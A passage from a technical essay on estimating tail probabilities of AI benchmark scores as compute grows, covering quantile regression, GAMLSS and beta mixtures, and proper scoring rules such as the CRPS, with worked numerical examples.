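√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the probability density of outcomes at the quantile. In the tail, f(q) is small and the error is large. For normally distributed scores, estimating the 0.98 quantile as precisely as the median takes about 5 times as many models, and the 0.999 quantile takes about 56 times as many. For the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the figures are 49 and 999. A regression can borrow information from nearby levels of compute, but only to the extent that the assumed curve is right.

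Even this formula fails when only a few outcomes lie beyond the quantile. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) developed a separate theory for that case. It restricts the tail to shapes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many draws. This brings back an assumption about the shape of the distribution at the far end of the tail, where the data are thinnest.

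### Curves that cross

Describing the whole distribution takes many quantiles, and if the forecaster fits each one separately, a lower quantile can end up above a higher one. Suppose the fitted median score is 20 + 10(x − 22), where x is log-compute, and the fitted 0.9 quantile is 35 + 5(x − 22). The lines meet at x = 25. At x = 26 the median is 60 and the 0.9 quantile is 55, so half of all models would score above 60 but only a tenth would score above 55, which is impossible. Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so the problem is hard to avoid in long extrapolations.

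Quantile curves can also cross within the range of the data. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (Chang, 2025) describes a method for measuring American school students' progress that estimates 100 quantiles of their current scores given their earlier scores. The curves crossed among students with high earlier scores, where a ceiling on the test had bunched the curves together. Benchmarks near saturation may be prone to crossing too, because the quantiles converge as scores approach 100%.

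The simplest repair is to sort the estimates at each level of compute. In the example, this changes the median to 55 and the 0.9 quantile to 60. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, proved that sorting never increases the total error across all quantiles, but it can make the estimate of a single quantile worse. If the true values were 60 and 70, sorting would raise the median's error from 0 to 5 points and reduce the 0.9 quantile's error from 15 to 10, so the sum of squared errors would fall from 225 to 125.

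Sorting may also hide an error in the assumed form of the curves. Random error can make curves cross in a small sample even when the assumed form is correct, but curves that would still cross with unlimited data have the wrong form. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend trying more flexible curves before sorting. They also suggest a test that rejects the assumed form if the sorted estimates fall outside a confidence region for the original ones.

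Another approach is to fit all the quantiles together and require them to stay in order. For 70,000 students and 100 quantiles, this requires nearly 7 million constraints. Chang developed a faster algorithm for such problems and compared it with sorting on simulated data, in 20 trials of 3,000 observations each. The typical error was 3.56 points for the joint fit and 1.12 points for separate fits followed by sorting. Chang treats the extra error as necessary for valid probabilities, but sorted estimates are valid too, so sorting is the better choice on this evidence. The true curves in the simulation never crossed, which suggests that the extra error came from the algorithm rather than the constraint.

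Other repairs build the order of the quantiles into the model. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) does this with a neural network that estimates all the quantiles jointly. Xuming He had earlier proposed a model in which the centre and spread of the distribution change with the inputs but its shape does not, so the quantiles cannot cross. Such restrictions can also make the estimates more stable. *A Roof Over Risk* (2026), a study of house prices in Hungary, cites a finding that non-crossing constraints are equivalent to shrinking the differences between the coefficients of neighbouring quantiles. This may help in the tail, where a quantile fitted separately would depend on very few observations.

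Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting only the 0.98 quantile, but a single quantile leaves out much of the distribution. Their curve gives the chance of a score above 70% only at the compute level where the curve reaches 70%.

### Logs and other changes of scale

Forecasters often fit curves to the logarithm of an outcome and then convert the results back. This conversion is exact for every quantile, including the median. If h is an increasing function, the τ quantile of h(y) is h applied to the τ quantile of y, because y ≤ q exactly when h(y) ≤ h(q). A decreasing function reverses the order, so the 0.02 quantile of loss, for example, corresponds to the 0.98 quantile of any measure that always rises as loss falls.

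Means do not follow this rule. Suppose three models can complete tasks that take a person 1, 10 and 100 minutes, respectively. The base-10 logarithms of these times are 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is 1, which converts back to 10 minutes, whereas the mean of the original times is 37 minutes. The converted value equals the median of the original times because the logarithms are symmetric. If the longest task took 1,000 minutes instead, averaging the logarithms and converting back would give about 22 minutes, but the median would still be 10 and the mean would be 337.

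If the natural logarithm of an outcome is normal with standard deviation s, the mean of the outcome is exp(s²/2) times its median. For loss, with s around 0.005, the two differ by only about 0.001%. The difference is much larger for quantities that vary by powers of ten, such as task length or the compute needed to reach a target. With a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the mean is 1.9 times the median and the 0.98 quantile is 10.6 times the median. Someone who reads the converted curve as the mean would then underestimate the mean by almost half.

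The rule also covers scores with a floor or ceiling. If a test records every result below zero as zero, the quantiles of the recorded score are the original quantiles with negative values set to zero, as Koenker notes for a standard model in economics. A forecaster can also fit the 0.98 quantile of log(m/(1 − m)), where m is a score between 0 and 1, and convert the result back to a score without any correction. The fitted curve may differ from one fitted to m directly, because the change of scale changes how much each miss counts relative to the others. The two curves agree only if the assumed form is right and the data are plentiful.

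The rule applies only when one quantity completely determines the other, so it does not cover a forecast that goes from compute to loss and then from loss to benchmark score. Models with the same loss can have quite different scores. Converting the 0.02 quantile of loss into a score does not give the 0.98 quantile of scores, because it leaves out this variation, which may account for most of the scatter in scores.

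### A high quantile or the best model

Zhang and colleagues argue against estimating the upper limit of capability by fitting a curve through the best score at each level of compute, mainly because the best score tends to rise with the number of models even if nothing else changes. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the best of 10 models scores 57.7 on average, the best of 100 scores 62.5 and the best of 1,000 scores 66.2. The 0.98 quantile of that distribution is 60.3 regardless of the number of models.

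This would distort a curve through the best scores, because the number of models varies with compute. The early 2025 data include 197 models built on Llama-3-8B but only 10 built on the much larger Llama-2-70B. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the smaller models would be about 6 points ahead on average. The curve would then decline with compute only because there were fewer of the larger models.

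Coverage also provides a direct check on a quantile curve. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no equivalent for a curve through maxima.

Their remaining concern is outliers. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The next best models from the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that several developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from training on the test questions.

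A 0.98 quantile gives less protection against outliers here than it may seem to. The leaderboard had only 22 models from this base in late 2024 and 25 in early 2025. With so few models, the 0.98 quantile at that level of compute is the highest score, even if that score is an outlier. The protection comes from fitting one smooth curve to models at many levels of compute.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the 0.98 boundary as a level that a competitive developer can reliably reach. But a model drawn at random from the population has only a 2% chance of exceeding it. With 50 independent draws, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 64%, and it takes 149 draws to raise that chance to 95%. Only a developer who is much better than average or makes many attempts can reliably reach the boundary.

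### When one model is enough

For planning a training budget, Zhang and colleagues are probably right that one rarely cares about the single best model anyone has trained. Risk assessment is different, because one dangerous model may be enough to cause serious harm. The number of attempts then belongs in the forecast. If n models are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that all of them score at or below y is F(y) multiplied by itself n times, so

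P(max > y) = 1 − F(y)^n

| Number of models | At least one above the 0.98 quantile | At least one above the 0.999 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A score that only one model in 1,000 exceeds is more likely than not to be exceeded once developers have trained 1,000 models. For there to be less than a 5% chance that any of the 1,000 exceeds the threshold, it would have to be at about the 0.99995 quantile. Zhang and colleagues have about 7,000 models across all levels of compute. Even if they all came from one distribution, we would expect fewer than one above that quantile, so no regression can estimate it from these data without an assumption about the shape of the tail.

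The best observed score depends on both the distribution of scores and the number of attempts, n. The formula separates the two, so a forecaster can change n to suit the question. For the next generation of models from the largest developers, n might be five, which gives a 10% chance that at least one exceeds the 0.98 quantile. For modified versions of a popular open-weight model, n could be in the thousands.

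The formula's main weakness is that it assumes models' scores are independent. Models that share a base, training data or methods tend to succeed and fail together, so the formula usually overstates the chance that at least one will exceed a high quantile. As an extreme example, if 1,000 models belonged to 50 families and every model in a family scored the same, the chance that at least one would exceed the 0.999 quantile would fall from 63% to 5%.

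Uncertainty about the distribution has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that no model can reach a capability and that each model has a 0.2% chance of reaching it. The average chance per model is 0.1%, the same as the chance of exceeding the 0.999 quantile, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 models succeeds is 43%. Averaging the chance per model before applying the formula would wrongly give 63%.

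The highest scores are also the most likely to contain errors. If the Benchmaxx result came from leaked test questions, including it in a forecast of the maximum would overstate capability. Excluding every isolated high score would be just as risky, because the first model with a dangerous capability might also look like an outlier. An evaluator can check such a score by testing the model on new questions of the same kind.

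## Modelling location, scale and shape together

Quantile regression can't estimate the chance of a score more extreme than nearly all those observed unless the forecaster assumes something about the shape of the tail. One option is to choose a named distribution, such as the normal, and let each of its parameters change with compute. *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (Rigby and Stasinopoulos, 2005) sets out a general framework for this, usually shortened to GAMLSS. Location is where the distribution is centred, scale is how widely outcomes scatter, and shape covers features such as skewness and heavy tails.

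All the quantiles come from one fitted distribution, so they cannot cross. *Nature Reviews Primer* (Umlauf, 2026), a summary of an introduction to the subject in *Nature Reviews Methods Primers*, lists exceedance probabilities among the quantities these models predict directly.

### How the models work

The forecaster first chooses a distribution with parameters θ₁ to θ_K. The normal has two, its mean and standard deviation, and other distributions add parameters for skewness or tail weight. Each parameter then gets its own equation:

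gₖ(θₖ(x)) = βₖ₀ + fₖ(x)

Here x is log-compute and fₖ is a straight line or a smooth curve. The link function gₖ keeps the parameter within its permitted range. For a standard deviation the usual link is the logarithm, because any value of log σ corresponds to a positive σ. A normal model with straight lines has two equations:

μ(x) = β₀ + β₁x

log σ(x) = γ₀ + γ₁x

If γ₁ is zero, the model is an ordinary mean-based fit with a constant error band. With γ₁ at 0.23, the standard deviation doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute.

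The fitting procedure looks for the coefficients that maximise a penalised log-likelihood:

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | θ₁(xᵢ), …, θ_K(xᵢ)) − ½ Σₖ λₖ βₖᵀPₖβₖ

The first sum is larger when the model gives higher probability to the outcomes that occurred. The second penalises curves that bend too much, a penalty that straight lines don't need. The vector βₖ holds the coefficients of the curve fₖ, the matrix Pₖ measures its roughness, and λₖ sets the strength of the penalty. Klein describes the basic algorithm, which updates each parameter's equation in turn and repeats the cycle until the estimates converge.

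Klein also shows how much the equation for σ can matter, using data on acute malnutrition among about 1,500 children in the Nigerian state of Kano. Two normal models had the same equation for the mean, but only one let the standard deviation vary with age and sex. The constant-variance model underestimated the risk of severe malnutrition in children younger than 10 months and overestimated it in those older than 40 months. The model with a varying standard deviation also had the lower (better) Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, at 5,428 against 5,462.

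### A threshold above the mean

Suppose a forecaster converts each benchmark score m to log-odds, log(m/(1 − m)), and finds that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 among low-compute models and 0.6 among high-compute models. The threshold for concern is 1.0 above the high-compute mean. If that mean is 0, which corresponds to a score of 50%, the threshold corresponds to 73%.

With equal numbers of low- and high-compute models, a constant-variance fit averages the two variances:

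σ = √((0.3² + 0.6²)/2) ≈ 0.47

This puts the threshold 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so under a normal curve a high-compute model has about a 1.75% chance of exceeding it. With the correct standard deviation of 0.6, the threshold is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean and the chance is 4.8%. The pooled model therefore understates the risk by a factor of 2.7, even though its central curve is exactly right. For low-compute models, it overstates the chance of a score more than 1.0 above their mean, giving 1.75% when the true figure is 0.04%.

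After correcting the spread, a forecaster still has to choose the distribution's shape. The table also includes a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than the normal. It is scaled to have the same standard deviation of 0.6.

| Distance above the mean | Normal, pooled σ = 0.47 | Normal, σ = 0.6 | Student t, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.75% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
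| 2.0 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 3.0 | Under 0.00001% | 0.00003% | 0.1% |

At a distance of 1.0, the spread matters more than the shape, and the t distribution gives a slightly lower probability than the normal. At 2.0, the t distribution gives a probability about 11 times as high as a normal with the same standard deviation, and at 3.0 more than 3,000 times as high. The shape also determines how much an error in the spread matters. At 2.0, using a spread of 0.47 instead of 0.6 divides the normal probability by about 35 but reduces the t probability only from 0.5% to 0.2%.

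The data will often be insufficient to determine which shape is right. Among 100 high-compute models, the expected number more than 2.0 above the mean is 0.04 under the normal distribution and 0.46 under the t distribution, so most samples of 100 would contain no such model under either.

Real leaderboards give some reason to doubt thin tails. The "Benchmaxx" model that Zhang and colleagues single out scored 2.2 higher on BBH, on the log-odds scale, than the next best model from the same base. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of a model scoring even 2.2 above the mean is less than one in 6,000. This is weak evidence about capability, though, because leaked test questions may explain the score.

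### A beta distribution for scores

The beta distribution is a natural choice for benchmark scores because it covers only values between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

y^(μφ − 1) · (1 − y)^((1 − μ)φ − 1)

where μ is the mean score and φ is the precision. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), so a higher φ means less scatter. With log-compute as the input, the two equations are:

log(μ(x)/(1 − μ(x))) = β₀ + β₁x

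log φ(x) = γ₀ + γ₁x

*Beta Regression in R* (Cribari-Neto and Zeileis, 2010) compares beta regression with fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the outcome. The coefficients in a beta regression describe the mean of the score itself, not the mean of its log-odds. The spread shrinks automatically as the mean approaches 0 or 1, and the distribution can be skewed.

The variance formula has the same form as that for the score on a test of n independent questions, with 1 + φ in place of n. If φ is 30, the models' scores therefore vary as much as they would if the models differed only by luck on a 31-question test.

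In the invented example below, the odds of a correct answer double with each tenfold increase in compute, while φ halves.

| Log-compute | Mean score | φ | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of a score above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 33% | 60 | 6.0 | Under 0.01% |
| 24 | 50% | 30 | 9.0 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 67% | 15 | 11.8 | 13% |

If the forecaster had instead held φ at 30, the chance at a log-compute of 25 would have been 4.9%. When φ is constant, the spread of the beta distribution changes only with the mean. The model needs a separate equation for φ to represent recipes becoming more varied as compute grows.

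Ordinary maximum likelihood fails when some scores are exactly 0 or 100%, because the beta density at those points is usually zero or infinite. A common fix is to move all the scores slightly inward. However, Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses*, show that the size of the adjustment can change the conclusions. They reanalysed reading scores for 44 children, 13 of whom had perfect scores. The evidence that the effect of IQ differed between dyslexic and other children ranged from weak to strong, depending on the adjustment.

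They discuss two better options. A hurdle model gives scores at the limits their own probability, which makes sense if those scores have a separate cause, such as an AI model scoring zero because it never answers in the required format. A censored model treats a perfect score as a sign of ability beyond the test's ceiling, which suits a benchmark that the best models have saturated. Kosmidis and Zeileis developed a censored version of beta regression that extends the distribution slightly past both limits and records anything outside them as 0 or 1.

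### A mixture for two groups of scores

A single beta distribution also poorly describes repeated runs that split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, because it can have two peaks only at 0 and 1. Suppose again that 30% of runs score 90% and the rest score 5%. A beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 21% chance of a score above 80%, which is closer to the true 30% than the normal curve's 10%. But it also gives a 14% chance of a score above 95%, which no run achieves.

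A two-component mixture gives each group its own beta distribution. Writing b for the beta density, one version is:

p(y | x) = π(x) · b(y; μ₁(x), φ₁) + (1 − π(x)) · b(y; μ₀, φ₀)

log(π(x)/(1 − π(x))) = α₀ + α₁x

log(μ₁(x)/(1 − μ₁(x))) = β₀ + β₁x

Here π(x) is the probability that a run belongs to the high-scoring group, whose mean μ₁ can rise with compute. The low-scoring group has a fixed mean μ₀. The chance of exceeding a threshold c is the weighted average of the chances in the two groups:

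P(Y > c | x) = π(x) · S₁(c | x) + (1 − π(x)) · S₀(c)

where S₁ and S₀ are the exceedance probabilities within each group. Suppose the high-scoring group has a mean of 90% and a φ of 20, so 92% of its runs score above 80%, while the low-scoring group has a mean of 5% and almost never does. If π is 5%, the overall chance of a score above 80% is 4.6%. If the odds of joining the high-scoring group triple with each tenfold increase in compute, then after two such increases π is 32% and the overall chance is 29%. Almost all of the change in risk comes from the weight π, which a model with a single centre does not include.

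Mixtures have helped with other kinds of language model data. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) examines how many language models in a group judge an item correctly. It reports counts with peaks near both ends, so most of the group tended to be right together or wrong together. A binomial distribution, which treats the judgments as independent, has one peak and implied that majority voting would make fewer errors as the group grew, but the actual error rate stayed about level. The paper instead uses a mixture of beta-binomial distributions, in which the chance of a correct judgment itself varies. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses beta distributions to turn language models' output into probabilistic forecasts. It found that a single beta did notably worse than a mixture, though going from three components to ten made little difference.

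Neither result concerns the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. The main difficulty in modelling those scores is still the need for examples from both groups. If every run so far has failed, the data contain no information about μ₁.

### Less restrictive alternatives

Other forms of distributional regression avoid committing to a named family. Transformation models estimate a function h that converts outcomes to a standard reference distribution, such as the normal:

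P(Y ≤ y | x) = Φ(h(y | x))

The model gives the probability that Y ≤ y at a given x as Φ(h(y | x)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and h must increase with y. If h(y | x) is (y − β₀ − β₁x)/σ, the model is an ordinary normal regression with constant variance. Klein explains that adding a term proportional to xy lets the spread change with x, and more complex terms let the shape change too. *Distribution-Free Location-Scale Regression* (Siegfried, Kook and Hothorn, 2022) keeps separate equations for location and scale but estimates the transformation h from the data, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a distribution in advance.

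These models can match quantile regression without letting the quantiles cross. *Conditional Transformation Models* (2012) compared the two approaches on 200 simulated observations and found that both recovered the true 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles about equally well. Klein found that the two also gave similar quantiles for the malnutrition data. But the flexibility helps only where there are data. Above the highest observed score, the tail depends on the reference distribution and on how the forecaster extends h, so the forecaster must still assume a shape for it.

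Distribution regression estimates exceedance probabilities directly. For a threshold of 70%, the forecaster records whether each model scored above it and fits a logistic regression:

log(P(Y > 0.7 | x)/P(Y ≤ 0.7 | x)) = a + bx

Repeating this for many thresholds builds up the whole distribution. Separate fits can be inconsistent, giving a score above 80% a higher probability than one above 70%, much like crossing quantiles. Each fit also uses only whether a model passed the threshold, not how close it came. If no model has passed, the best-fitting probability is zero at every level of compute, even if the latest models are only one point below the threshold.

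Density regression models the probability density itself, often as a mixture of normal curves whose weights, centres and spreads can all depend on the inputs. With enough components, such a mixture can approximate any smooth density. Engression, a more recent method, instead trains a neural network to generate samples from the conditional distribution. Klein's comparison shows that the shape can be hard to identify even with a fairly large sample. For girls aged 6 months, a flexible tree-based method found two peaks in the distribution of malnutrition scores and predicted held-out data better than a version restricted to normal errors. For girls aged 54 months, a three-component mixture produced two peaks, but the tree-based method did not.

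### Compared with quantile regression

Hohberg, Pütz and Kneib (2018), in *Treatment effects beyond the mean using GAMLSS*, argue that GAMLSS can be more precise than quantile regression, especially in the tails, if the chosen distribution is appropriate. This is because every observation helps to estimate the location and scale, which together determine the tail. With normal scatter at a single level of compute, estimating the 0.98 quantile directly takes about 2.7 times as many models, for the same precision, as calculating it from the estimated mean and standard deviation. For the 0.999 quantile, it takes about 15 times as many.

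But a wrong distribution can give a precise but badly wrong answer. Suppose log-odds scores follow the t distribution in the worked example, but the forecaster fits a normal curve and gets the mean and standard deviation exactly right. The fitted 0.98 quantile is 1.23 above the mean, close to the true value of 1.27, but the fitted 0.999 quantile is 1.85 above the mean, when it should be 3.04. More data would not correct this error. The gain in precision is greatest far out in the tail, where the error from choosing the wrong family is also largest.

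Hohberg and colleagues recommend quantile regression when one particular quantile is of interest, and *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models* (2026) makes the same recommendation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, estimate a capability boundary at the 0.98 quantile, and with thousands of models they have less need for a distributional assumption. A forecaster who has only 50 models, or who needs the probability of passing a threshold beyond the 0.999 quantile, has little choice but to make one.

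GAMLSS can also include random effects, which are adjustments shared by all observations in a group. Giving each base model its own adjustment would account for some of the similarity among the 197 models built on Llama-3-8B. The forecast for a model from a new base would then depend on the variation between bases, so one popular family would not dominate the estimate.

### Checking the fit

The main diagnostic is the quantile residual:

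r = Φ⁻¹(F(y | x))

F is the fitted cumulative distribution function. For example, a score at the model's 0.98 quantile has a residual of 2.05. If the fitted model is right, the residuals follow a standard normal distribution, whatever distribution the forecaster chose for the scores.

Hohberg and colleagues applied this check to food consumption in more than 4,000 Mexican households. They compared a log-normal distribution with the Singh-Maddala distribution, which has an extra shape parameter. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 3.

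| Quantile residuals | Log-normal | Singh-Maddala | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Skewness | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 6.0 | 3.1 | 3 |

The residuals of both models had almost the ideal variance, so checking the variance alone would not have revealed that the log-normal's upper tail was too light.

Variance that changes with compute can produce high kurtosis in pooled residuals even when the distribution at each level of compute has no heavy tails. In the worked example, the log-odds scores are normal at each level, but the pooled model's residuals have a kurtosis of about 4.1 because they combine a narrow group with a wide one. Switching to a t distribution with constant variance would add heavy tails but leave the change in variance unmodelled. Checking the residuals separately at low and high compute would show whether the kurtosis comes from heavy tails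 or changing variance.

With few models, these checks have little power. The standard error of the kurtosis is roughly √(24/n) for normal data, which is 0.08 for 4,000 observations and 0.7 for 50. A kurtosis of 4 would clearly stand out from the normal value of 3 with 4,000 observations, but not with 50.

### The cost of extra parameters

A straight line with constant normal scatter has three parameters. Letting the spread change with compute adds a fourth, and the beta regression above also has four. A t distribution with a changing spread and estimated degrees of freedom has five, and the two-component mixture has seven.

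How many of these a forecaster can estimate depends on the size of the effect. Suppose half the models have low compute and half have high compute, with normally distributed outcomes in each group. With 25 models per group, the log ratio of the two standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.2. A doubling of the spread, which is 0.69 on this scale, would be clear, but an increase of 30% would not. With five models per group, the standard error is about 0.5, and even a doubling could easily be due to chance. Shape parameters need still more data because they depend on the few most extreme outcomes. Hohberg and colleagues therefore suggest simpler equations for skewness and kurtosis in small samples.

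Maximum likelihood can add to the problem by underestimating the scatter. Grün, Kosmidis and Zeileis (2012) warn in *Extended Beta Regression in R* that it can substantially overestimate the precision parameter φ in a beta regression, which makes confidence intervals too narrow. An overestimated φ would also make the predicted tail too thin. Their software offers corrections for this bias, as well as mixtures of beta regressions.

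Statisticians disagree about how often the extra complexity is worthwhile. Zeileis (2025), in *Un-debunking the GAMLSS myth*, describes a dispute over reference values for lung function, in which one paper claimed that much simpler piecewise linear models work just as well. Rigby, Stasinopoulos, Zeileis and others, several of whom developed GAMLSS or its software, rejected this claim in a published reply. According to *Statistics*, a University of Innsbruck news article about the *Nature Reviews* introduction, choosing a model means balancing the research question against the available data and computing power.

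For a scaling law based on a few dozen models, a reasonable compromise is to estimate the centre and perhaps a trend in the spread, then report the exceedance probability under several plausible fixed shapes. In the worked example, the probability of exceeding a threshold 2.0 above the mean would range from 0.04% to 0.5%, entirely because of differences in the assumed shape, which the forecaster could not test with the data.

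## How to score a tail forecast, and the evidence from economics

A normal distribution, a t distribution and a quantile regression can all fit the same benchmark scores and still give very different probabilities of an extreme result. A forecaster can choose between them by scoring each on outcomes that were not used to fit it. Economists have done this for the lower tail of GDP growth, comparing quantile regression with simpler models over decades of data.

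### Calibration and sharpness

The basic requirement is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A standard check uses F(y | x), the probability the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 2% of them are above 0.98. The quantile residuals used to check GAMLSS models are the same values converted to a normal scale.

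A tail forecast should be sharp as well as calibrated. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distributions. Suppose benchmark scores rise with compute, but a forecaster ignores compute and predicts the combined distribution of all scores for every model. Across all models, 2% of scores will exceed the stated 0.98 quantile, so the forecast passes the calibration check. But it lacks sharpness, and it gives the largest and smallest models the same chance of a dangerous score.

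A proper scoring rule measures both qualities at once. It assigns a penalty S(F, y) to a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y, and it satisfies

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] when Y follows G

for every pair of distributions F and G. A forecaster who believes G can therefore do no better on average than to report G. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper.

One common choice is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the observed outcome. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of this score on the fitting data. The score requires a full density, so it can't assess a forecast that consists of a single quantile.

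### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution instead of the density:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, the integrand is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below z. The CRPS adds up these errors over all thresholds. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

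The CRPS is also twice the integral of the pinball loss ρ over all quantile levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ(y, q_τ) dτ

where q_τ is the forecast's τ quantile and ρ uses the same τ. To see why, take a threshold z below y. The squared error there is F(z)², which equals the integral of 2τ from 0 to F(z). The levels in that range are the ones whose quantiles lie at or below z. As z rises to y, each level with q_τ below y therefore contributes 2τ over a distance of y − q_τ, which is twice its pinball loss. Above y, the squared error is (1 − F(z))², and the same argument gives 2(1 − τ)(q_τ − y).

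For example, suppose a forecast spreads its probability evenly over scores from 0 to 100, and the model scores 80. The first formula gives

∫₀⁸⁰ (z/100)² dz + ∫₈₀¹⁰⁰ (1 − z/100)² dz ≈ 17.1 + 0.3 = 17.3

after rounding, and the integral of the pinball loss gives the same total. A forecaster who fits every quantile by quantile regression is thus minimising the CRPS piece by piece. Someone who fits only the 0.98 quantile can use the pinball loss at that level as the score.

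### Putting weight on the tail

The ordinary CRPS depends very little on the extreme tail. If outcomes are normal and the forecast is exactly right, the quantiles above 0.98 contribute only about 0.2% of the average score. A threshold-weighted version gives more influence to the outcomes that matter:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The simplest weight function w(z) is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) describes the resulting score as an ordinary CRPS computed after moving all the probability below the threshold onto the threshold. With a threshold of 70 in the example, an outcome of 80 has a weighted score of 5.9. Every outcome at or below 70 scores 0.9, because the forecast gave some probability to scores above 70.

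The weighted score remains proper, and it is common in weather forecasting. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one on heavy rain. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) provides software for this and other weighted scores, with examples from meteorology and economics.

Weighting has limits, however. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses proofs that, under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. To assess the tail, the paper favours checking calibration there directly, although proper scores remain useful for ranking imperfect forecasts.

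The CRPS also gives more weight to cases with greater uncertainty, as *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) explains. For a correct normal forecast, the average CRPS is 0.56 times the standard deviation. If benchmark scores vary twice as much among high-compute models as among low-compute ones, each high-compute model counts about twice as much in the average. That may suit a risk forecaster, but it should be a deliberate choice. The logarithmic score does not weight cases this way.

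### Why scoring only the extreme cases fails

After a surprising event, people tend to ask who predicted it. If forecasts are judged only when the outcome is extreme, always predicting an extreme becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose outcomes have density g, and an evaluator multiplies the logarithmic score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. The forecast with the best expected score is then proportional to w(y)g(y) rather than g(y). If the evaluator counts only models that score above 70%, the best forecast puts all its probability above 70%, so a forecaster who believes the chance of such a result is 2% would do best to report 100%.

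Lerch and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and random noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and the variance of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution, a standard normal. The "extremist" knew the same things as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better.

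| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The cutoff of 1.64 selects about the highest 5% of outcomes. The extremist had the best score when only those outcomes were scored. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the forecasters correctly because it also counts the false alarms. But under it, the scores of the perfect and unconditional forecasters differed by only about 5%, compared with 24% under the ordinary CRPS.

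The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. They add that it is safe to group cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome. For example, an evaluator could take every model that a forecaster gave at least a 10% chance of passing a threshold and count how many passed. Selecting models by compute is also safe, because the forecaster knows the compute in advance.

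They also tested whether weighted scores make a wrong tail easier to detect. In one experiment, the data were normal and the rival forecast was a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. They used Diebold–Mariano tests, which check whether two average scores differ by more than chance would explain. Far out in the tail, a one-sided test based on the ordinary logarithmic score was much more likely to detect the difference than tests based on weighted scores.

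The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. When one of two fully specified distributions is the truth, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods, as a difference in logarithmic scores does. Real forecasts are usually all wrong to some degree, but weighted scores are still useful because one forecast may be better in the centre and another in the tail.

### How little data the tail provides

Suppose a forecaster states a 0.98 quantile for each of 100 independent models. If the forecasts are right, two models should exceed their quantiles on average, but there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that none does. If the true rate of exceedance were 4%, twice the stated rate, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer, so a record that looks perfect can come from a forecast that understates the risk by half.

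The number of models needed to detect an error follows from a standard approximation. Let p₀ be the stated rate of exceedance and p₁ the true one. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the error,

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²

With p₀ at 0.02 and p₁ at 0.04, n is about 390. An exact test needs a slightly larger n. The table gives n for a doubled rate at other quantiles.

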